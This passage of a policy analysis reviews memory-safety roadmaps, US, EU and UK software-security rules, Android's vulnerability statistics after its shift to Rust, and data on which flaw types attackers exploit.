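A memory-safety roadmap is a public plan in which a maker explains how it will reduce, and eventually eliminate, memory-unsafe code in its products. CISA and its partners want the chief executive or another business leader to sign it, because they regard the problem as one of business strategy. They ask for six elements:

1. **Phases with dates and outcomes.** The router company might choose a language, try it on one new component, identify its most dangerous C code and then rewrite that code.
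2. **A date for new systems.** After this date, the company writes new code only in a memory-safe language.
3. **A training plan.** Developers need time to learn to write and debug the new language and to fit it into the way the company builds its products.
4. **A plan for outside code.** This covers libraries in C and C++ that the company uses but did not write, including open-source ones.
5. **A transparency plan.** The company reports progress, perhaps every three or six months, and describes what went wrong as well as what worked.
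6. **A plan for vulnerability records.** Each CVE the company publishes should state the type of coding error, using a standard catalogue called CWE, so that outsiders can see whether memory errors are falling.

The second element probably matters most, since a company can adopt it without rewriting anything. It stops new projects from adding memory-unsafe code. The sixth lets customers check the results, although it relies on the maker to label its own mistakes honestly.

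The agencies suggest starting with small new projects, where developers' first mistakes will do little harm. When a team replaces an old component, it can run both versions side by side and retire the old one once the results consistently match. Code that handles secret keys, opens network connections or processes users' files should be rewritten early, but only if the team already knows the language well. A careless rewrite of a login system could introduce a logic bug that the old code did not have.

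The agencies urge software makers to act immediately but set no minimum speed. A company could promise to finish in 2050 and still have a roadmap in the required form, so a customer comparing two roadmaps would have to judge whether either was fast enough.

### The US position in December 2026

Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, the two senior advisers who ran Secure by Design, announced in April 2025 that they were leaving CISA. A third, Jack Cable, had left at the end of the Biden administration. The acting director said at the time that the agency remained committed to the principles but that its approach would "evolve", Cybersecurity Dive reported. In November 2026 Zabierek and Lord launched the Software Safety Institute, a charity that continues to argue for secure by design from outside government.

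CISA, the agency they left, has shrunk. TechCrunch's *US cybersecurity agency CISA reportedly in dire shape amid Trump cuts* reports that it lost about a third of its staff over the administration's first year and that its work on secure software was among the areas that suffered. SC Media's *CISA unimpeded by recent cuts, official says* puts the losses at more than a thousand staff and almost $500 million in funding, but also reports the view of Nicholas Andersen, a senior CISA official, that the agency remained highly functional. In October 2026 CISA published a strategy for the next four years, which Geller (2026), in *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan*, calls ambitious for an agency still recovering from the cuts. A month later Michael LoSapio, the nominee for director, avoided questions about budget, staffing and priorities, according to Geller (2026), in *Trump’s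 CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities*.

Secure by Design continues as advice from CISA, with fewer people to promote it. CISA's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), a December bulletin, still calls it an initiative. In the August 2026 review, the agency again asked makers to eliminate common classes of vulnerability and to publish roadmaps for the classes that remain.

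The results of CISA's Secure by Design pledge are hard to measure. Cybersecurity Dive counted more than 250 signers in April 2025, and Nextgov's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025) put the number at about 300. Signatures show interest, but most of what is known about companies' actions after signing comes from their own progress reports. Help Net Security concludes that years of voluntary pledges have underdelivered, and criticises CISA's review for not examining why.

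There seems to be no official register or public count of the makers that published a memory-safety roadmap by CISA's deadline of 1 January 2026. Google set out its approach to memory safety in 2024, in an account by Rebert and Kern, but one large company's strategy is weak evidence of what the rest of the industry has done. The deadline carried no penalty, and CISA was still asking for roadmaps eight months after it passed, which suggests that many makers had not produced them.

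Government purchasing might have supplied more pressure. A 2022 rule required federal agencies to obtain a signed statement from software producers that they followed secure development practices. The rule did not require any particular programming language, but the statement was a condition of sale, and the government could have added requirements to it. *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026) rescinded the rule on 23 January 2026. Vought, who directs the White House budget office, called the process "unproven and burdensome" and said it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (Inside Government Contracts, 2026) describes the change as a move away from one approach for all agencies. Each agency may still use the old form or write its own terms, so an agency could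 still ask its suppliers for a roadmap.

The rescission fits a wider move away from regulation. President Trump's cybersecurity order of June 2025 had already withdrawn prescriptive federal IT mandates (Mayer Brown, 2026). The Biden administration's 2023 strategy proposed shifting liability for insecure products towards software makers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Analyzing "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America"* (2026) finds no new regulation or greater liability for US companies in the strategy that succeeded it.

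The White House's *President Trump’s Cyber Strategy for America* (2026) has about three pages of substance. In it, the administration promises to cut compliance burdens and to "address liability", but doesn't explain whether that means more liability or less, though the surrounding sentences suggest less. The strategy doesn't mention memory safety or secure by design, but it includes a general promise to build secure technologies that protect privacy "from design to deployment".

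### Binding law in Europe and a voluntary code in Britain

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, makes secure design compulsory for most hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. As adopted, it applies in stages, starting on 11 June 2026 with the rules for the bodies that assess whether products comply. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours of learning of one. The main duties apply from 11 December 2027. A maker that breaks the core rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

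The act requires makers to assess the risks of a product and design it to an appropriate level of security. They must sell it without known exploitable vulnerabilities, with secure default settings and a limited attack surface, and they must handle vulnerabilities for a support period, normally at least five years. These requirements don't specify a programming language or include memory safety, so a product written in C++ can comply.

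The act may still favour memory-safe languages indirectly. An overflow breaches its ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities only from the time it is discovered until the maker fixes it. As AI makes flaws easier to find, a company with a lot of C code will have more of them to fix before each release and more fixes to supply afterwards. Technical standards could also add detail to the act's requirements, and a product that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to comply.

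Volunteers who develop open-source software outside commercial activity have no duties under the act. Foundations and similar bodies that support open-source projects for commercial use have lighter duties and face no fines. A company that builds a free library into its product must exercise due diligence on the library. The US roadmap guidance similarly places responsibility on the company.

The revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) deals with compensation and explicitly treats software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. A court judging whether a product was defective has to consider relevant cybersecurity requirements, and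 a maker can be liable for failing to supply a security update that was within its control.

The directive doesn't require memory safety either. A claimant could argue that a preventable buffer overflow falls short of the safety people are entitled to expect, but a court would have to accept that argument. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, or damage to property or data. The directive excludes property used only for professional purposes, and any data used for professional purposes, even if it is also used privately. A hospital that loses a week's work to ransomware could not use the directive to recover its own losses, although a patient injured by the attack might have a claim. Much of the ordinary cost of insecure software therefore stays with business customers.

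The UK government's Software Security Code of Practice, published in May 2025, sets out 14 principles for organisations that sell software to other organisations. The principles cover design and development, the build environment, deployment and maintenance, and communication with customers. Under the code, makers should follow secure by design and secure by default principles throughout development, and a senior leader should answer for the results. The code is voluntary, and none of its principles requires a memory-safe language. Britain's cyber agency had already gone further in December 2023, when it joined the agencies of the US, Australia, Canada and New Zealand in calling for roadmaps for adopting memory-safe languages.

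### Crime and espionage first, AI later

When CISA and its partners called for roadmaps, they argued that memory errors make up a large share of known flaws and that attackers routinely exploit them. They expected migration to make attacks harder by forcing attackers to look for other kinds of flaw, but did not promise that it would end cybercrime or espionage. In June 2025, CISA's *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* cited risks to national security and critical infrastructure, and NSA's announcement cited data breaches, crashes and disrupted operations, but neither mentioned AI.

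AI appears in the 2026 strategy mainly as something to protect and as a tool for defenders. The White House wants AI to detect intruders and defend federal networks, but it does not cite AI-driven attacks as a reason to change how companies write software.

Help Net Security reports that CISA's August 2026 review urges software makers and customers to act quickly because the agency expects a surge in AI-enabled vulnerability discovery and attackers who can automate every step of an exploit. The review recommends the same measures CISA has recommended since 2023. The AI forecast adds a reason to adopt them sooner, but the case for them doesn't depend on it.

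Other official and industry responses to AI put more weight on repairing flaws quickly. In July 2026 the White House set up "Gold Eagle", a clearinghouse to share and patch software flaws that AI discovers (Hale, 2026, *White House launches 'Gold Eagle' cybersecurity clearinghouse to share and patch AI-discovered software flaws*). More than 200 companies have signed a letter of 27 August about cyber defence in the age of AI. *The Collective Cyber Defense letter wrote your next vendor questionnaire* (2026), an opinion article, draws three measures from the letter: coverage, speed of containment and whether fixes work. A software maker could do well on all three while continuing to write new products in C++.

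Zabierek and Lord argue that advice to update faster and use AI in defence makes customers work ever harder to deal with other people's defects, though they do not object to either measure. They point out that the flaws AI is finding are of kinds that were already common 20 years ago. A clearinghouse can help with those flaws now, while a roadmap mostly determines how many there will be to find later.

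## Android's evidence that safe new code lowers the total

Android, Google's phone operating system, runs on billions of devices. Around 2019, four years before CISA asked software makers for roadmaps, Google began shifting new Android code towards Java, Kotlin and later Rust, while leaving most of the existing C and C++ in place. Google has published results since then, so Android offers a test of premise 1, that migration removes a large share of serious vulnerabilities.

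### Counts and shares since 2019

The figures come from Android's security bulletins, which regularly list the flaws Google has fixed. According to Google's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022), they include critical and high-severity flaws that outside researchers reported through the company's reward programme, as well as flaws reported internally.

| Year | Memory-safety vulnerabilities | Share of all Android vulnerabilities |
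|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% |
| 2022 | 85 | 35% |
| 2023 | slightly more than in 2022 | lower than in 2022 |
| 2024 | 36 (projected) | 24% |
| 2025 | no count given | below 20% |

The figure of 35 per cent for 2022 comes from a passage that LWN quotes in *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13 (Google security blog)*. Elsewhere in the same post, Google gives 36 per cent. For 2024, Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) reported 27 memory safety flaws up to the September bulletin and extrapolated to 36 for the year. The Hacker News (2025) later reported fewer than 50 for the year, which is consistent with the projection but doesn't confirm it.

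A share can fall because other flaws rise, and dividing each count by its share shows that this happened here:

2019: 223 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 293 in total, so about 70 other flaws

2022: 85 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 243 in total, so about 158 other flaws

2024: 36 ÷ 0.24 = 150 in total, so about 114 other flaws

The number of other flaws more than doubled by 2022. If it had stayed at 70, the memory-safety share that year would have been 55 per cent instead of 35. Researchers may have turned to other kinds of flaw as memory errors became scarcer, though Google's figures don't show whether they did. The count of memory errors is better evidence than their share because it doesn't depend on the number of other flaws. That count fell by 84 per cent between 2019 and the 2024 projection. For 2025 Google published only the share, so that year's figure is the weakest in the series.

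The total also gives every flaw equal weight, regardless of severity. In 2022 memory errors were 36 per cent of the flaws in the bulletins, but Google reports that they made up 86 per cent of the critical ones and 89 per cent of those an attacker could exploit remotely. Over the preceding few years they made up 78 per cent of the Android flaws that attackers were confirmed to have used. A memory error can give an attacker everything the compromised process can reach, including a route to other processes, whereas a flaw that bypasses a permission usually exposes one kind of data, and only to an app already on the phone. The fall in memory errors therefore probably reduced risk by more than the fall in the total suggests.

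### What the "70 per cent" counts

Google compares Android's 24 per cent with an industry norm of 70 per cent. That number has several origins, which count different things.

Microsoft's figure, which CISA cites, dates from 2019 and covers all the company's CVEs, regardless of severity. Chrome's dates from 2020 and covers only the 912 high- or critical-severity bugs that had affected released versions of the browser since 2015. Memory errors are over-represented among serious flaws, so a 70 per cent share of all flaws is a stronger result than the same share of serious ones.

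Later versions of the claim are limited to memory-unsafe code. Google (2024) says that memory errors cause about 70 per cent of severe vulnerabilities "in memory-unsafe codebases", and CISA's "two-thirds", quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, covers only flaws in memory-unsafe languages. Google separately estimates that 75 per cent of the CVEs used in zero-day exploits are memory errors, but this figure reflects what attackers choose to exploit, not how common memory errors are in code generally.

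joshlf's estimate that memory-safe languages would prevent 70 per cent of vulnerabilities fits programs written in C and C++, but not software as a whole. An online shop written in Python will have few memory errors of its own, so moving it to Rust would prevent almost none of its vulnerabilities.

The condition also makes Google's comparison with the industry norm a little unfair to everyone else, since Android contains a great deal of Java. It is better to compare Android with itself in 2019, when it also contained a great deal of Java and memory errors were 76 per cent of its flaws.

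### How old code gets safer

Memory errors in Android fell even though most of its code was still memory-unsafe in 2024. Google's explanation is that most vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code. Old code has fewer and fewer left because people keep finding and fixing them.

Suppose that every remaining flaw has the same chance of being found and fixed in any year, however old it is. The flaws from one batch of code then decline exponentially:

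share left after t years = e^(−t/λ)

Here λ (lambda) is the average lifetime of a vulnerability in years, and e is about 2.718. Half of the vulnerabilities are gone after 0.69 × λ years. Google's simulation used an average lifetime of 2.5 years, based on Android and similar projects, which gives a half-life of about 1.7 years. After five years, e^(−2) = 0.135 of the vulnerabilities are left, so the vulnerability density (vulnerabilities per million lines of code) is 7.4 times lower than in new code.

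The formula has independent support. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) studied 5,914 vulnerabilities from 11 open-source projects, including the Linux kernel, Firefox and Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome. They traced each fix back through the project's version history to estimate when the faulty lines were added. A single estimate could be wrong by two or three years, but the errors largely cancelled out in averages. An exponential curve fitted about 98 per cent of the data well. The average lifetime was 1,501 days, or 4.1 years, which implies that new code has 3.4 times the vulnerability density of five-year-old code. Project averages ranged from about 2 years in Chromium to about 7 in OpenSSL. Within a project, memory errors lasted no longer than other kinds of flaw, so it is reasonable to use the same formula for them.

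An invented product shows what happens when only new code changes. Its C++ programmers add 100 memory errors at the start of each year, and people find and fix 100 during the year. With an average lifetime of 2.5 years, about 33 per cent of the flaws present come to light each year, so a steady 100 finds implies a stock of about 303:

303 × 0.33 ≈ 100 found, leaving 203

If all new code is memory-safe from then on, it adds no memory-safety flaws to the stock, and the number found the next year is 203 × 0.33 ≈ 67. The table continues the calculation. In its last column, the programmers phase out C++ gradually, adding 80 flaws in the first year, then 60, 40, 20 and none.

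| Years after the change | Flaws found: C++ stops at once, lifetime 2.5 years | Flaws found: C++ stops at once, lifetime 4.1 years | Flaws found: C++ phased out, lifetime 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 67 | 78 | 93 |
| 2 | 45 | 61 | 82 |
| 3 | 30 | 48 | 68 |
| 4 | 20 | 38 | 52 |
| 5 | 14 | 30 | 35 |

In this example, the number of vulnerabilities found falls by 65 to 86 per cent in five years, even though nobody rewrites any old code. Google ran a more realistic simulation, in which the code base doubles every six years and the change to memory-safe languages takes ten years. Although the amount of memory-unsafe code kept growing, the number of memory-safety vulnerabilities fell because so much of the unsafe code was old.

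By Google's numbers, writing a million new lines in Rust instead of C++ prevents about seven times as many flaws as replacing a million lines of five-year-old C++ would remove. Google therefore concentrates on making Rust work smoothly alongside existing C++ and does not plan a general rewrite.

Old code may only look safe because nobody searches it. The lifetime study's average includes only flaws that somebody found. Alexopoulos and colleagues considered this problem and doubted that researchers treat old code very differently from even older code. But their data give some grounds for worry. The average lifetime of the flaws fixed each year rose by about 43 days a year, and they think it more likely that programmers keep adding flaws about as fast as they fix them than that the old flaws are running out. Four of the five longest-lived flaws in their checked data had been in the Linux kernel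 for around 5,000 days, and two of those were found by a fuzzer that developers had been using on Linux for years.

In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues studied 22 years of the OpenBSD operating system and nine years of Firefox. Both became less vulnerable over time, but the researchers found that today's developers don't necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors. This agrees with the decay model, in which the improvement comes from repair. However, the model assumes that people search for vulnerabilities at a steady rate, which may no longer hold if AI can search old code cheaply.

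### Why Android fell faster than the model

Android's count fell faster than the model alone can explain. By 2022, three years in, it was 38 per cent of its 2019 level, and the projection for 2024 was 16 per cent. Those figures are close to the table's column in which C++ stops at once, but Google didn't stop at once. Android 13, released in 2022, was the first version in which most new code was memory-safe, and only about 21 per cent of its new native code (C, C++ and Rust) was Rust. According to *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025), Google's own programmers were still adding more C++ than they deleted in 2025. What Google did looks more like the gradual column, which has 68 per cent left after three years and 35 per cent after five.

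Something else must have helped, unless Android's flaws are much shorter-lived than Google assumes. Google accepts that the results beat its simulation and suggests that parallel work on the old code may be the reason. During these years, Google added a hardened memory allocator and several tools for detecting memory errors on users' phones, and it fuzzed more of its code. Better detection can temporarily raise the count before lowering it, because the flaws it uncovers go into the bulletins.

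In 2022 Google cautioned that correlation isn't necessarily causation, but argued that the tools couldn't explain the whole change, since other projects had used them without any major shift in their mix of vulnerabilities. The argument is fair, and the industry's long plateau around 70 per cent supports it, but it would be stronger if Google had named the projects and compared them with Android year by year. The change of language probably caused a large part of the fall, though nobody outside Google can say how large.

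Google also decides which reports become entries in a bulletin. Jesse Li-Yates, an independent security researcher, filed 95 reports on Google's phones over about a year and received $250 in total. Li-Yates (2026) says in *justafewbugs* that Google closed his reports of eight flaws as duplicates or as not being vulnerabilities, and that the flaws were later fixed in shipped code, some with an added bounds check. This is one side of a dispute about money. If he is right, the bulletins leave out some real flaws. But that would explain the downward trend only if Google had left out many more memory errors in 2024 than in 2019, which his account doesn't show.

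Repeating Android's result also depends on how much new code a company controls. Google chooses the languages for new Android components, trains its programmers, and can pay for the tools that connect Rust to C++. In 2024 it also gave the Rust Foundation $1 million to improve how the two languages work together. A maker of office routers that assembles products from a chip supplier's C code and some open-source libraries controls much less new code, so its vulnerability count would fall more slowly even with the same policy.

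### The surge in fixes in 2026

Google does not appear to have published a memory-safety count or share for 2026, but it has fixed more flaws overall. CyberScoop reports that the March update covered 129, the most in one month since April 2018. 窓の杜's *2026年11月のAndroidセキュリティ情報、216件の脆弱性* (2026), an article on a Japanese software news site, counts 216 in November, of which 23 were critical, against 25 in October. Google fixed another 85 in December with a new Android release, including two that let an attacker run code on a phone without the user doing anything, according to The Hacker News' *Google Fixes Android Video Decoder and IMS Flaws That Could Allow RCE* (2026).

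Part of the jump from month to month comes from scheduling. In 2025 Google moved to a mainly quarterly cycle, and Android Authority (2025) notes that the long December bulletin that year followed two with only a handful of flaws each. The December bulletin also listed flaws in parts from chipmakers such as Qualcomm and MediaTek, whereas Google's 2025 memory-safety share covers code in the Android platform, so the monthly totals can't simply be added to the series above.

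AI probably accounts for some of the rest. SecurityWeek describes a surge of vulnerability reports made with widely available AI tools, so large that one major reward programme for open-source software stopped accepting new reports. Google also raised its rewards for Android flaws, which would lead more people to look for them even without AI.

We don't know whether this has reversed the fall in memory errors. If a fifth of November's 216 flaws were memory errors, that would be about 43, more than Google projected for all of 2024. So the count could have rebounded even if the share stayed below 20 per cent. A rebound wouldn't by itself mean that the policy had stopped working, because faster searching finds more of the old flaws now and leaves fewer for later years. If the policy were failing, there would be memory errors in recently written code. Google would have to publish the age and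 language of the faulty code, as well as the number of flaws, to show which was happening.

### One near-miss in 5 million lines of Rust

The yearly series combines old and new code written in different languages. A direct comparison of languages starts from a flaw that Google caught in 2025, just before it would have shipped. The flaw was in unsafe code in CrabbyAVIF, a Rust library that decodes AVIF images. A bounds check was wrong, according to OSV's *ASB-A-419563680* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, so a malformed image could make the program write past the end of a buffer.

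Combined with other bugs, the flaw could have helped an attacker take control of a phone remotely without the user doing anything. It scored 8.1 out of 10 for severity. The flaw never reached a public release, but Google assigned it the identifier CVE-2025-48530 so that the fix would get high priority. Google patched it in August 2025.

Even in a released version, an attacker could not have exploited this overflow on a phone using Scudo, Android's default memory allocator (the code behind calls such as `malloc`). Scudo puts large blocks between guard pages, stretches of memory that the program isn't allowed to touch. The overflow was linear, meaning it wrote byte after byte from the end of the buffer, so it had to run into the guard page, where the processor stopped the program. Vander Stoep calls the protection deterministic because it doesn't depend on luck or on a secret the attacker might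 guess.

The crash also helped Google notice the bug, which might otherwise have corrupted memory silently. But the crash report didn't make clear that an overflow was the cause, which slowed the response until Google fixed the reporting too. Scudo is not yet mandatory, and some phone makers use other allocators. Guard pages also wouldn't stop some memory errors, such as a write that skips past the guard page and lands far beyond the buffer.

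Vander Stoep uses this bug to estimate the density of memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android's Rust:

1 flaw ÷ 5 million lines = 0.2 per million lines

For C and C++ he gives a historical density of close to 1,000 per million. The ratio of the two densities is about 5,000, though Google claims only "more than 1000x". Even the lower claim rests on a single bug, so it is worth checking how much the ratio would change if the count were higher.

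The count of one could be low by chance. If such bugs turn up independently, finding one is compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level, with a true average of up to about 5.6. That would be 1.1 per million lines, still about 900 times lower than the figure for C and C++.

The Rust code is also young, so people have had less time to find its flaws. Android had about 1.5 million lines of it in December 2022 and 5 million in November 2025. A rough estimate of the undiscovered flaws can assume that the earlier lines were four years old on average by November 2025, and that Android added the rest at a steady rate over the previous three years. By the decay formula, people would then have found about half of the flaws if the average flaw lifetime is 2.5 years, or about 40 per cent if it is 4.1 years. The true density of flaws would be 2 to 2.5 times the observed density.

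The figure for C and C++ is more doubtful. In 2022 Google reported densities above 1 per thousand lines for "many" C and C++ components, including media, Bluetooth and NFC, which are among the parts of a phone most exposed to attack. At 1,000 per million lines, even 5 million lines would contain 5,000 memory errors, more than 22 years' worth at the 2019 rate. The figure probably either describes the worst components or includes many flaws that never appeared in a bulletin.

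Even if the fair figure for C and C++ is only 100 per million, Rust is still about 36 times better on its least favourable estimate, 1.1 × 2.5 ≈ 2.8 per million. Projects in the same language can differ widely, and Shi and colleagues found almost a tenfold gap between Firefox and OpenBSD, but a factor of 36 is well beyond that. Google's factor of 1,000 is uncertain, but it seems hard to avoid the conclusion that the reduction is more than 90 per cent.

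Much of the doubt about Rust concerns its unsafe code, which makes up about 4 per cent of Android's Rust, or 200,000 lines. At the C and C++ rate of 1,000 flaws per million lines, that code would contain 200 memory errors, and at a tenth of that rate it would contain 20, but Google had found one. Vander Stoep isn't sure why there are so few. He suggests that programmers review unsafe blocks more carefully and can reason about each one separately, and that Rust still applies most of its checks inside them.

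### Fewer rollbacks and shorter reviews

Google's data also cover the effort of writing safe code. When a change to Android causes an unexpected problem, the team may roll it back, or remove it in a hurry. Vander Stoep reports that medium and large Rust changes are rolled back about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Rust changes also spend about 25 per cent less time in code review, where other programmers check them before they go in, and need about 20 per cent fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size.

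To make the comparison fair, Google compared Rust and C++ changes only within the same size class. Rust tends to do slightly more per line, which if anything favours C++. Google also counted only changes by its own Android platform developers, many of whom write both languages, so the gap is less likely to reflect differences between two groups of people. It tracked the figures from 2023 to 2025 to see whether Rust's advantage faded as more programmers took it up, and found that Rust's rollback rate kept falling.

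However, changes of the same size can differ in difficulty. Programmers often use Rust for new components, while many C++ changes are made to old programs, where a small edit can break a distant part of the program. Some of the difference between the two languages may therefore come from working on new code instead of old. A better test would compare new components in Rust and C++ written by the same people in the same period.

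For a company deciding whether to migrate, the rollback figure probably matters more than the review time, since one bad change can hold up several teams and delay a release. But Google's charts have no units for either, and a fourfold reduction would prevent far more rollbacks if one in 20 C++ changes is rolled back than if one in 2,000 is.

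## Whether migration pays against ordinary crime and espionage

Android's figures show that a large company can cut its memory errors. Premise 2 also requires that the cut be worth its cost against ordinary attackers, even if AI adds nothing to the threat. That depends on how those attackers get in, and companies that sell phone spyware work very differently from ransomware gangs.

### Spyware and state espionage

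Google's threat intelligence group counted 90 zero-days used by attackers in 2025, up from 78 in 2024 (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026, *Look What You Made Us Patch*). About 35 per cent of those in 2025 were memory errors, compared with the 67 per cent that Google's Project Zero team reported for 2021.

The two teams may classify flaws differently, but attackers have also changed targets. In 2025, 43 of the 90 zero-days were in products for businesses, such as firewalls and the VPN gateways through which staff reach a company network from outside. Many of those flaws involved injection, in which an attacker hides commands in input that the program passes to a database or operating system, or faulty checks on who may do what. The other 47 were in products for end users, mainly operating systems and browsers. Google gives no memory-error share for each group, but the totals set an upper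 limit for the second:

90 × 0.35 ≈ 32 memory errors

32 ÷ 47 ≈ 68 per cent, if all of them were in end-user products

The true figure is lower, because some business products have memory errors too. It is probably still well above 35 per cent, since Charrier and colleagues name use after free as a top route into browsers and operating-system kernels. The mix was similar a year earlier, when use after free, command injection and cross-site scripting (planting a script in a web page that others view) led Google's list, according to Security Affairs.

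Companies that sell spyware concentrate on phones and browsers. In 2025 Google attributed more zero-days to them and their customers than to traditional state espionage groups, for the first time since it began counting. The state groups more often break in through office networks. Just over half of the zero-days Google attributed to them were in security appliances and other devices at a network's edge. Safer phone code would therefore give a lot of protection against spyware vendors but only partial protection against intelligence services.

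Researchers at Unit 42, part of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, found the phone spyware LANDFALL in six image files uploaded to a public malware-scanning site between July 2024 and February 2025. The file names suggest that attackers sent the images over WhatsApp, and the uploads suggest that there were targets in Iraq, Iran, Turkey and Morocco. The images exploited an out-of-bounds write in a Samsung image-decoding library. Samsung received a private report of the flaw in September 2024 and released a fix in April 2025.

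The library was C++ code running without a sandbox, inside a Samsung service that regularly scans the phone's pictures. According to Charrier and colleagues, this one flaw gave attackers every image and video on the phone. Android's allocator, Scudo, gave little protection because the attackers could choose how far past the buffer to write and skip its guard pages. A bounds check in safe Rust would have blocked the write at any offset past the buffer.

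Unit 42 thinks the attack may have worked without any action by the victim. Google has no evidence of that and believes someone who didn't know the sender would have had to tap the image. Unit 42 also lists microphone recording and location tracking among LANDFALL's abilities, but it inferred much of this from the first component and did not recover the later ones. It has not identified the seller or the buyer.

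The benefit of preventing such an attack is hard to price, because few people are targets and the harm to a journalist or dissident may be prison or death. The maker's cost is easier to assess, because Samsung could spread the expense of a safe image decoder over every Galaxy phone it sells.

### Ransomware and fraud

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches from November 2024 to October 2025. Leaving aside employees' mistakes and misuse, 31 per cent of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability, 16 per cent with phishing, 13 per cent with stolen credentials and 6 per cent with pretexting, in which an attacker invents a story to talk someone into giving access.

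Vulnerabilities ranked above stolen credentials for the first time in the 19 editions of Verizon's Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR). Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that the data predate the surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research and attributes the change to slow patching. The figures therefore fairly represent the threat from ordinary crime and espionage.

Ransomware was involved in 48 per cent of the breaches. Most victims refused to pay, and those who did paid a median of $139,875. Many gangs buy stolen credentials from brokers instead of breaking in themselves, so a company that runs only software written in Rust can still lose its files to them. Among ransomware victims with an earlier credential leak, half had suffered the leak within the 95 days before the attack.

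When financially motivated groups exploit vulnerabilities, they mostly use ones that already have a fix. Google linked only nine of the 2025 zero-days to such groups, and only two of those to operations that ended in ransomware. SecurityWeek highlights two cases among the flaws that ransomware groups exploited that year. One is CitrixBleed 2, a memory error much like Heartbleed, in which a malformed login request makes a Citrix gateway return stray pieces of its memory. The other is a pair of flaws in Oracle's E-Business Suite that were not memory errors. Criminals were using them against Oracle customers by 9 August 2025, weeks before a patch, and then wrote to executives demanding money.

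An attack on SonicWall's remote-access appliances shows how little the choice of language can matter. Charrier and colleagues obtained an exploit that first forged a login token for the built-in administrator. It then ran commands through the appliance's Java web application by using a deserialization flaw, in which a program rebuilds an object from untrusted data. Finally, it took full control through a zero-day in a service that SonicWall had written in Python. Java and Python are both memory-safe, but memory safety does not stop a program from carrying out unsafe instructions that its programmers wrote.

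### Exploited vulnerabilities by type

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue lists flaws that the agency has confirmed attackers are using. Aviatrix (2026), a network security company, analysed all 1,612 entries up to 5 June 2026 and could classify 1,236 of them by type.

| Type of flaw | Number | Share of classified flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | 379 | 30.7% |
| Injection | 272 | 22.0% |
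| Authentication and access control | 160 | 12.9% |
| Input validation | 124 | 10.0% |
| Path traversal (reaching files outside the permitted folder) | 93 | 7.5% |
| Deserialization | 64 | 5.2% |
| All others | 144 | 11.7% |

Memory errors are the largest group but not a majority. Aviatrix suspects that they are more common among the 376 unclassified flaws, many of which are old. Memory errors would make up 47 per cent of the total (755 of 1,612) if all 376 were memory errors, and 24 per cent if none were.

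More recent data show nearly the same result. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses* (2026) ranks the coding errors behind 182 exploited flaws that CISA listed between June 2024 and June 2025. The top ten errors account for 104 of the flaws, and 32 of those 104, or 31 per cent, are use after free, out-of-bounds writes or heap overflows. Operating-system command injection ranks first, with 20 flaws. According to the security firm Cyble, it also led among the 245 flaws that CISA added during 2025, with 18, compared with 11 for use after free.

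CISA's catalogue misses many flaws that attackers exploit. The security firm VulnCheck keeps a broader list, and *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports 495 additions to it in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 of those flaws against its decoy machines, and CISA had listed only 12 of the 61. A third of the 495 were in website content management systems, largely WordPress plugins. Those plugins use PHP, a memory-safe language, so memory errors probably make up a smaller share of VulnCheck's list than of CISA's.

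### Recorded flaws, exploited flaws and losses

Types of software flaws rank very differently among all recorded flaws than among those attackers exploit. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* (2026) ranks cross-site scripting first among all recorded flaws and tenth among exploited ones. Database injection is second among recorded flaws but missing from the exploited top ten, while use after free rises from seventh to second.

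One explanation is that automated scanners find some web flaws easily, so the records include many bugs that are useful to few attackers. A use after free is harder to find but can give an attacker control of a whole process. Command injection, which rises from ninth to first, and missing authentication, which rises from 21st to fourth, can also give an attacker control, with less work. The out-of-bounds read is a memory error too, but it usually only leaks data and drops from eighth to outside the top ten, so attackers don't favour memory errors as such. MITRE adds that defenders can detect some kinds of attack much more easily than others, which also affects the ranking.

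CISA's list doesn't measure losses, because it counts each flaw once however many victims it has. Suppose that spies use a phone flaw against 30 people, while criminals use a gateway flaw to steal $200,000 from each of 3,000 companies. Each flaw adds one entry to the list, although the gateway flaw causes $600 million in losses.

Nobody seems to have published losses broken down by type of flaw. A rough substitute is to combine Verizon's share of break-ins that began with a vulnerability and Aviatrix's share of exploited flaws that were memory errors:

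0.31 × 0.307 ≈ 0.10

On this estimate, about one break-in in ten starts with a memory error. The estimate assumes that the average memory error leads to as many break-ins as the average injection flaw, which may overstate memory errors' share. Of the flaws that CISA links to ransomware, 54 per cent are simple to exploit over a network with no login and no action by the victim, compared with 42 per cent of all flaws in the catalogue. Charrier and colleagues note that injection and deserialization flaws often give attackers reliable control without the complexity of a memory exploit.

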